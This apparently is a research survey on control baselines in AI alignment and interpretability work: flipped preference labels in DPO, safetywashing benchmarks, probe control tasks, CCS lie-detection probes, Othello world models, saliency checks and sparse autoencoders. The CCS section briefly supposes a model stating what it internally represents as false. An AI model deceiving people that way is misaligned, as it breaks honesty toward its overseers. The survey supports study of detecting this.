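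In the second stage, the wording of the principles seemed to matter. Models trained for too long became overly harsh or used stock phrases to tell users they were valued and cared for. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help, and using 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using one. These observations were mostly informal, but they concern qualities that a harmlessness score can miss.

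Such a score can show that a procedure made responses less harmful according to the judge, but not which principle was responsible or whether the model follows any particular one. Models trained on two constitutions that both forbid help with crime could get the same score even if the constitutions give opposite instructions about medical advice. Bai and colleagues note that an assistant that answers everything with "I don't know" would also be harmless. The score also depends on the judge's instructions. In this study, Bai and colleagues instructed crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful responses over evasive ones, and suspect that this is why models trained only to be helpful scored much closer to models trained to be both helpful and harmless than they had in earlier work.

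An AI judge's choices depend on which principle it applies. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B apply each of 185 principles to pairs of responses from 1,800 conversations, then compared its choices with people's. Agreement averaged 57.8%, where guessing would give 50%, and ranged from 51.1% for a principle called "No User Relationship" to 62.5% for "Close Caregiving". The odds of agreement were 27% higher for positively worded principles than for negatively worded ones.

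Differences between trained models were harder to find. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained two versions of a Llama-3 model on the same 11,230 conversations, one with 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and one with 15 of those 58. For the last row of the table, a judge compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's on each of the 58 principles.

| Measure | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
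|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak test (higher is safer) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Misuse test (higher is safer) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Average win rate against the starting model | – | 45.5% | 45.9% |

Both trained models did better than the starting model on the safety tests, but they lost to it slightly more often than they won in comparisons based on the principles themselves. The two models were also strong and weak on the same principles. "Medical Advisory Caution" was not among the 15 principles used to train one model, yet that model won 63.3% of comparisons on it, and the model trained with all 58 won 62.0%. "Humanity First" was in both constitutions, and both models won less than 25%. The list of principles seems to have affected what the models learned less than something the two runs shared, perhaps the conversations.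 However, the judge was another copy of Llama-3-8B and may have applied abstract principles badly.

The 10-point difference on the jailbreak test suggests that the choice of principles can matter, although there was only one model per constitution. Training a third model with an irrelevant constitution would show how much of the improvement depended on having relevant principles. Kyrychenko and colleagues also describe a study by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about what is good for humanity were enough to produce a relatively harmless assistant. Specific principles gave better control over finer details of behaviour. A test of a constitution's content should therefore measure behaviour on which the compared constitutions disagree.

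### Flipping the preference labels

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that many studies have found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels, whether the annotators were people or language models. Even so, experiments with DPO show that the labels matter.

DPO trains a model to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it minimises

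−log σ( β · log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − β · log[π(l) / π₀(l)] ),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities under the trained and frozen models, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how closely the trained model stays to the frozen one.

In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on about 170,000 dialogues with human preferences, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. They measured how often the trained model's implied reward ranked unseen pairs correctly. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) used the same model and data but also flipped labels according to length, to create a false preference for shorter responses. The table shows DPO's accuracy in both studies.

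| Labels flipped | Random flips, Wu and colleagues | Random flips, Cho and colleagues | Length-based flips, Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

In the first study, flipping 40% of the labels reduced DPO's lead over guessing from 13.6 points to 5.2, a loss of more than 60%. In principle, the accuracy needn't have fallen at all. Liang and colleagues prove that if a fraction η of labels is flipped at random, the best possible DPO model predicts a preference with probability

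P_noisy = P + (1 − 2P) · η,

where P is the true probability. If 80% of people prefer response A, flipping 40% of the labels lowers this to 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.4, or 56%. Response A is still the favourite, so unlimited data would lead to the same ranking. With limited data, such a weak signal is easily lost. Flipping half the labels would put every pair at 50% and turn the experiment into a true placebo condition.

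Length-based flips lowered accuracy more than random flips at every rate, and flipping 10% of labels by length lowered it more than flipping 40% at random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but the model learns a false rule from mistakes that follow a pattern. Accuracy didn't fall steadily as length-based flips increased, so the individual figures are noisy, but the gap between the two kinds of flip was always between 4 and 11 points. An experiment with random flips may therefore greatly underestimate the harm from a biased judge. Real preference data already contain a length bias in the opposite direction.

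Labels also affect the quality of a model's responses. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model. The model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 17.1% before training, 32.1% after training on the original labels, and 25.1% after training with 20% of the labels flipped. Flipping the labels removed almost half of the gain. Three further runs on the original labels scored between 30.4% and 33.0%, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the drop.

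Some methods are designed to be less sensitive to wrong labels, which makes their results harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues' variant of DPO, Dr. DPO, gives less weight to pairs whose labels are unlikely under the model. With 40% of labels flipped at random, its accuracy fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. But its win rate, judged by GPT-4 against the responses people had preferred in the dataset, rose from 56.7% to 61.7%, while ordinary DPO's fell from 54.4% to 49.0%.

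Wu and colleagues present the 61.7% as a sign of robustness. It is also a reason to doubt that the win rate measures what the method learned from the labels, since the win rate rose when many of them were wrong. A placebo run with half the labels flipped could help settle this. Dr. DPO was also not robust to every kind of error. When Cho and colleagues flipped 40% of labels by length, its accuracy fell to 44.9%, below both ordinary DPO and guessing. Once a model has learned the false rule about length, the correct labels may be the ones that look implausible.

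### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Even if each part of the training works, the benchmark may not measure safety. A larger model, or one trained on more data, may score higher on a safety test without any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting such gains in general capability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and rescaled them so that every test had the same mean and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, adjusting the benchmarks so that higher always meant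 safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rank the models identically, and −100% means the order is reversed.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in oversight experiments) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Writing responses that people would prefer | 78.7% |
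| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks were about as strongly correlated with capability as an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied have this problem.

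A benchmark's name is a poor guide to which half it belongs to. Two common measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% with accuracy. The first was the Brier score, which in simplified form is

Brier score = (squared calibration error) + (average of p(1 − p)),

where p is the model's actual accuracy at each level of confidence, and lower scores are better. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. The second measure uses only the calibration error and gives both models a perfect zero.

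A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Models that know more may repeat fewer misconceptions, in which case TruthfulQA correctly records an improvement, but the score can't show that a safety technique caused it. Ren and colleagues infer that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve. The correlation is also calculated across different models, so it reveals little about comparisons that hold the model fixed. For example, the Brier score can still be a good way to compare two calibration techniques on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that researchers tend to stop holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular.

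The cause of a correlation may also be unclear. Companies that can afford to train more capable models may also spend more on safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if capability didn't improve safety. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. WMDP scores correlate with capability about as strongly as QuALITY scores do, but negatively, so a developer can't raise them just by building a more capable model.

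*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely on isolated, single-turn interactions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied four benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, using up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct.

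Wang and colleagues compared the models with a placebo that answers "unsafe" every time. If a fraction q of the records is unsafe, this placebo has an F1 score of 2q / (1 + q). In R-Judge q is 0.527, so the placebo scores 0.690. Five of 21 real models scored lower, even though all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. Averaging the accuracies on safe and unsafe records instead gives the placebo 0.5 and o3-mini 0.76.

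How strongly R-Judge scores correlate with capability also depends on the measure used. Across 20 models, the rank correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 but only 0.16 for the share of safe records recognised. The correlation for safe records had been 0.85 across the first nine models, which is a reason for caution about any correlation based on few models.

Wang and colleagues found that three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models quite differently, so they aren't interchangeable as general measures of safety. Even a single benchmark may measure several properties at once. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) proposes two ways to check this for HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. If one underlying tendency explains the results, a single dimension should account for which items models pass and fail, and knowing who developed a model should not help predict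 its score.

AgentHarm, another of the four agent benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model can look safe because it refuses or because it is too weak to finish. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the less capable models, had the best score. But after Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test across 19 models. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the correlation suggests that AgentHarm measures something about harmful compliance that general knowledge doesn't explain.

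## Probes on untrained networks and on random labels

A safety benchmark measures what a model writes or does. Researchers use probes to try to measure what the model's network represents, and they usually credit a good probe result to the network's training.

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through a trained network, records the activations at one layer, and fits the probe to predict the labels from those activations. The network doesn't change. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts. A *linear probe* can use only weighted sums of the activations. A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) probe has one or more hidden layers, so it can learn more complicated rules.

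If a probe labels nouns, verbs and other parts of speech with 97% accuracy, the network may have learned to represent parts of speech. But most English words have one usual part of speech, so the network may only be passing on the identity of each word, and the probe may have learned the parts of speech from its many labelled training examples. Running the same probe on an untrained network shows how much of the accuracy is available without the network's training, and training the probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise.

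### What random weights preserve

The activations of a network with random weights still depend on its input. Suppose a network represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, and a random layer multiplies that list by a random matrix to produce 4,096 numbers. A linear probe can almost certainly undo the multiplication, so it can compute from the 4,096 numbers anything it could compute from the original 300.

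In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, because the sentence could in principle be reconstructed from them. They apply this argument to BERT, but it also applies to untrained networks that meet the same condition.

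Random layers can even make classes easier for a probe to separate. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) relies on Thomas Cover's 1965 result that a linear rule is more likely to be able to separate classes after a nonlinear function maps the data into many dimensions.

### Untrained encoders

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared LSTM networks trained on different tasks, such as translation and predicting the next word. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal state. As a baseline, they also trained their MLP probe on a frozen LSTM with random weights.

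The table shows how accurately probes label parts of speech from each network's first LSTM layer. The language model was trained on 63 million sentences. The "memorised tags" column gives the score for always choosing a word's most frequent tag. The last column gives the untrained network's placebo share, using that score as the baseline.

| Probe training data used | Memorised tags | Untrained network | Language model | Placebo share |
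|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% | 56% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 26% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% | below 0% |

With all the data, the untrained network came within 3 points of the language model. With 1% of the data, it was 20 points behind and scored lower than a baseline of memorised tags. The gap also widened on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical categories, where the placebo share fell from 64% to slightly below zero.

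Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To check that the networks preserve the necessary information, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activations. Probes on the untrained networks did this more accurately than probes on any trained one. The language model's higher accuracy on parts of speech therefore can't come from preserving more information about the surrounding words.

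Training can also discard information that a probe needs. One encoder, trained on a million sentences to predict the neighbouring sentences, reached 88.6% on parts of speech, 5 points below the untrained network. A network that fails to beat an untrained one may still have learned something that doesn't help with the probe's task.

Wieting and Kiela compared two well-known sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into one list of numbers, with three kinds of random encoder. The ten test tasks included judging film reviews and detecting paraphrases. InferSent, which needs a large set of labelled sentence pairs, beat the best random encoder by only 1.7 points on average. SkipThought, which took about a month to train, scored 0.4 points lower than the best random encoder, though it used older word representations.

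These random encoders combined word representations that had already been trained on large amounts of text, so the experiment measures what training the encoder adds to those. The best random encoders achieved about 65% of InferSent's gain over simply pooling the word representations. Part of their gain came from using more dimensions. A random projection from 300 to 4,096 dimensions raised accuracy at classifying questions from 81.5% to 88.8%.

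The results also depended on the task. A random projection identified which word a sentence contained with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for InferSent and 79.9% for SkipThought. But it scored 49.8% at detecting swaps of two adjacent words, no better than guessing, because it ignores word order. On the same task, SkipThought scored 69.4% and a random encoder that reads words in sequence scored 62.9%.

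### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the trained network and replaced the labels. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "love" drew the tag for numbers, then "love" counted as a number in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

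selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

They used the first layer of ELMo, a language network that represents each word in its context.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real labels, but it was much better at memorising. On the task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the MLP did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, didn't reliably help.

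Low selectivity shows that a probe could have reached its high score by memorising, but not that it did, since the same probe may use different information when the labels are real.

High selectivity isn't enough to show that training taught the network the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. But Hewitt and Liang also probed an LSTM with random weights that took ELMo's trained word representations as input. The linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6, although the LSTM had learned nothing. On ELMo's second layer, accuracy was almost the same, at 96.6%, but selectivity was 31.4. Hewitt and Liang infer that individual words are harder to recognise from the second layer, so the probe must be using something else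 that ELMo learned.

The way researchers randomise the labels affects what the control can detect. If each word gets one random label, a probe can memorise the labels and apply them to the same words in new sentences. If researchers shuffle labels freely across examples, memorising them doesn't help with new examples, so even a very powerful probe will score near chance on those. *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. On one task, control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while real probes reached at least 99.97%. The near-chance control accuracy is good evidence against a flaw in the testing procedure, but it provides little evidence about how much the probe could have learned by itself.

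*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to a different confound, the position of a state in the model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether an internal state from that reasoning will work when researchers patch it in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

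### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues reject the choice between a representation that encodes grammar and a probe that learned the task. They define probing as estimating mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. Every probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a more accurate one gives a tighter bound. On this view researchers should always use the best probe they can train, and penalising memorisation makes no sense. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity rewards probes for being bad at something that is part of knowing a language.

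They instead compare BERT with a representation of each word that ignores its context. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than this baseline in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, it did so in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was 12% of the total uncertainty.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by this argument, a perfect probe reveals facts about language and nothing about the network if the activations contain everything in the sentence. The probe would find the same information in a random network. They conclude that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, but they don't offer a way to measure this. Some of their own estimates show why a measure is needed. In several languages, BERT appeared to contain less information than the baseline, which is impossible in theory and happened because the probes had limited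 data.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how few bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and she uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a probe that learns quickly produces a short message. Voita and Titov also use a second, "variational" code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe itself.

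Code length distinguishes real labels from random ones very well. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real labels and 91.9% on random ones, but the variational code was 85 kilobits long for the real labels and 470 for the random ones. On the layer below, which doesn't use context, accuracy was higher on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still much longer (267 kilobits against 163).

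It is less clearly an improvement for comparing trained and random networks. Voita and Titov randomized the weights of ELMo's upper layers but kept its trained word representations. The next table shows how much of the trained layer's gain over word representations the random layer also achieved, calculated from their results. The "online" code is the one with repeated retraining.

| Task and measure | Words only | Random layer | Trained layer | Placebo share |
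|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, accuracy | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% | 68% |
| Parts of speech, variational code | 483 | 273 | 209 | 77% |
| Parts of speech, online code | 462 | 294 | 192 | 62% |
| Phrase types, accuracy | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% | 16% |
| Phrase types, variational code | 1,181 | 877 | 603 | 53% |
| Phrase types, online code | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 12% |

Code lengths are in kilobits, and lower is better. The two codes give very different shares for phrase types, and neither code's share is consistently far below the share for accuracy. The choice of task matters at least as much as the choice of measure. Random layers produce most of the gain on parts of speech, but by two of the three measures they produce little of the gain on phrase types.

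*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether only the probe can learn random labels. Its method, which recasts probing as a prompting task, reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. The pretrained network may therefore help with random labels too. Hewitt and Liang's results also show that accuracy on random labels depends on the network as well as the probe. The same linear probe scored 75.7% with the untrained LSTM but 65.2% with ELMo's second layer.

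### Looking for beliefs without labels

Alignment researchers want a probe for truth because a model may output a statement that its network represents as false. Training such a probe normally requires labels, and people can only label statements according to what they believe. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to avoid this problem.

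CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the network's activations for both, then rescales the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Finally, it trains a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true by minimising

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²,

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalises indecision, since a probe that always answered 0.5 would otherwise be perfectly consistent. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features of a language model other than truth would be so consistent under negation, as their paper explains.

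*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions fits the objective perfectly. For example, a probe could give p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the objective would then be zero for every question. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute such a property from real activations, or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

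"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested CCS on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, which was given film reviews and asked whether each was positive. With ordinary prompts, CCS predicted the right answer well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In many of the 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, CCS instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

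A more realistic distraction had a similar effect. When the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative, CCS predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In another test, Alice's opinion had to be inferred from earlier examples in the prompt, which showed that she disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies but remained accurate on other topics.

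In all of these experiments, an ordinary probe trained on the correct labels still worked well. This positive control showed that the activations still contained information about the right answer.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. PCA uses the same pairs of texts but does not use consistency, so the comparison is in effect an ablation of CCS's central idea. The two methods agreed more often than expected from their accuracies. According to a 2023 analysis by Scott Emmons, which they cite, PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from the contrasting pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the remaining assumption that truth is the most prominent difference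 left once rescaling has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No".

Chance accuracy is also too low a baseline for CCS. Its objective doesn't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood, so the researchers use the correct labels to decide which is which. A probe that is right 30% of the time then scores 70%, and even a random probe averages above 50%. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a probe with random parameters as their baseline. Film reviews need a second baseline because their wording alone can reveal whether they are favourable, as the example of BERT with random weights showed.

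CCS may still find what a model knows when truth happens to be the most prominent feature, but the objective gives no reason to expect that. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more consistency conditions would help, because a capable model probably also represents what other people believe, and those beliefs can be just as consistent. They also caution that their probes may not have found Alice's beliefs, because a probe that detected whether the two opinions in the prompt matched would give the same results.

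*Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) examines CCS and a method that trains on labelled statements. Farquhar and colleagues report that the paper's 2023 version found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth. Labels remove the ambiguity in the objective, but the probe may then learn the task from the labels. Mao and colleagues propose random-reward training as a kind of probe partly because its rewards contain no answers to learn from.

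### A case that passes: Othello

Researchers can test a probe more thoroughly when they know exactly what the network ought to represent. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, a board game in which each move places a disc and turns over the opponent's discs that it traps. The model saw only lists of moves, such as "E3, D6", and never the board or the rules. After training, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, since a model trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time when tested on all four.

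Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. They used the same probes on a network with random weights. These are the error rates at the seventh of eight layers:

| Probe | Random weights | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.7% | 22.2% |
| MLP | 26.2% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%, so the random network has a placebo share of about 46% with the MLP probe. It beats this baseline because a square is occupied if somebody has played there, and random weights preserve much of the list of moves. Working out a disc's colour is harder because it may have changed several times. Training the network removed 94% of the errors that remained with random weights.

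The same results make it unlikely that the probe learned the rules of Othello by itself. If it could work out the board from a record of the moves, it should have done well on the random network too. Replacing the linear probe with an MLP lowered the error by 20.5 points on the trained network but by only 2.5 points on the random one.

The linear probe alone would have made the trained network look little better than the random one, with a placebo share of 74%. Later work found that the problem was the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) was 90.8% accurate after the first layer and 99.5% accurate by the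 sixth. When a trained network barely outperforms a random one, the researcher may therefore have trained the probe to predict the wrong property.

Accurate probes still don't show that the network uses what they find. Li and colleagues tested this by adjusting the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour, then checking whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They report that these adjustments could control the model's output. The later study with "mine" and "yours" labels achieved accurate control by just adding and subtracting vectors. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learn the layout of the board and represent it in similar ways.

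## Sparse autoencoders, saliency maps and steering against random controls

Unlike a probe, which can only find a property that a researcher has thought to look for, a *saliency map* doesn't need a chosen property. It marks the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, that mattered most to a classifier's decision. Researchers often judged such maps by eye before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depend on the classifier at all.

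### Saliency maps of a randomised classifier

The simplest map shows the gradient: for each pixel, how much the score for a class such as "bird" would change if that pixel changed slightly. *Guided backpropagation* does the same calculation but discards negative values on the way back from the output to the image. *GradCAM* uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. *Guided GradCAM* multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together.

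Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. A randomised classifier can't recognise what is in an image, so a map that explains its decisions should change. The gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave nearly the same map however much of the network was random.

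Those maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of why a classifier answered "bird", even if the outline doesn't depend on the classifier.

For two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. Both methods multiply a gradient by the image, so the bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the comparison ignored the sign of each pixel's value, but fell to zero almost at once when it kept the signs.

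A second test used new classifiers, trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These classifiers did no better than guessing on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the classifier's answer.

### Criticism of the saliency test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the randomization test with one that blurs patches of an image and checks whether the classifier's score changes most where the saliency map has its highest values. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on the blurring test, although it had failed the randomization test.

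Part of their explanation is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't respond to it either, so an accurate map should leave the grass blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its outputs often remained strongly correlated with the original ones. These are good reasons not to expect a completely different map after partial randomisation, but they don't explain why guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when every layer was random.

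Passing the test is also weak evidence. A common measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the method appears highly sensitive to the weights. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in these networks resemble noise, which may be partly why gradient maps pass.

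The choice of images also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. When an image has a single object, outlining everything is the same as outlining the relevant object, so the test can't distinguish a good method from an edge detector.

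### How to score a sparse autoencoder

Language-model researchers face a similar problem with *sparse autoencoders*. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that the model stores more concepts than it has units, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It approximates a list of activations x as

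x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b,

where the d's are learned directions, b is a constant, and nearly all the z's are zero for any given token. One part of the autoencoder, the *encoder*, computes the z's from x. The other, the *decoder*, holds the directions. Each pair of z and d is a *latent*, and an autoencoder may have tens of thousands of them.

There are too many latents to interpret by hand, so researchers automate the job. A language model writes a short description of a latent, such as "words for measurements", based on passages where the latent is active. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in new passages. In *detection* scoring, it picks out the passages that activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, it gets passages with certain words marked and predicts whether the latent is active on those words. Accurate predictions give the latent a high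 interpretability score.

### Autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether that score depends on the language model having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of them. An *embedding* is the list of numbers a model first uses to represent a token.

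| Version | What remains of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | Nothing: these are the weights from before training |
| Re-randomised | The mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, plus the trained embeddings |
| Noise control | All the weights, but each token gets a new random embedding every time it appears |

They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher than the random ones. The trained and random models were also closer to each other than to the noise control on measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations.

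The noise control shows that the scoring procedure doesn't give every latent a high score. But this test is easy to pass, because a description of a text can't predict activations that don't depend on the text's words.

Heap and colleagues found that latents from the trained and random models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it generally stayed low, so many latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

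This probably accounts for much of the result. A contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* points out that "activates on this token" is the easiest description to write and to predict from. A latent for the word "nature" can therefore score as well as or better than a latent for a subtle idea. The thread also quotes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents too, but couldn't make sense of most of the others.

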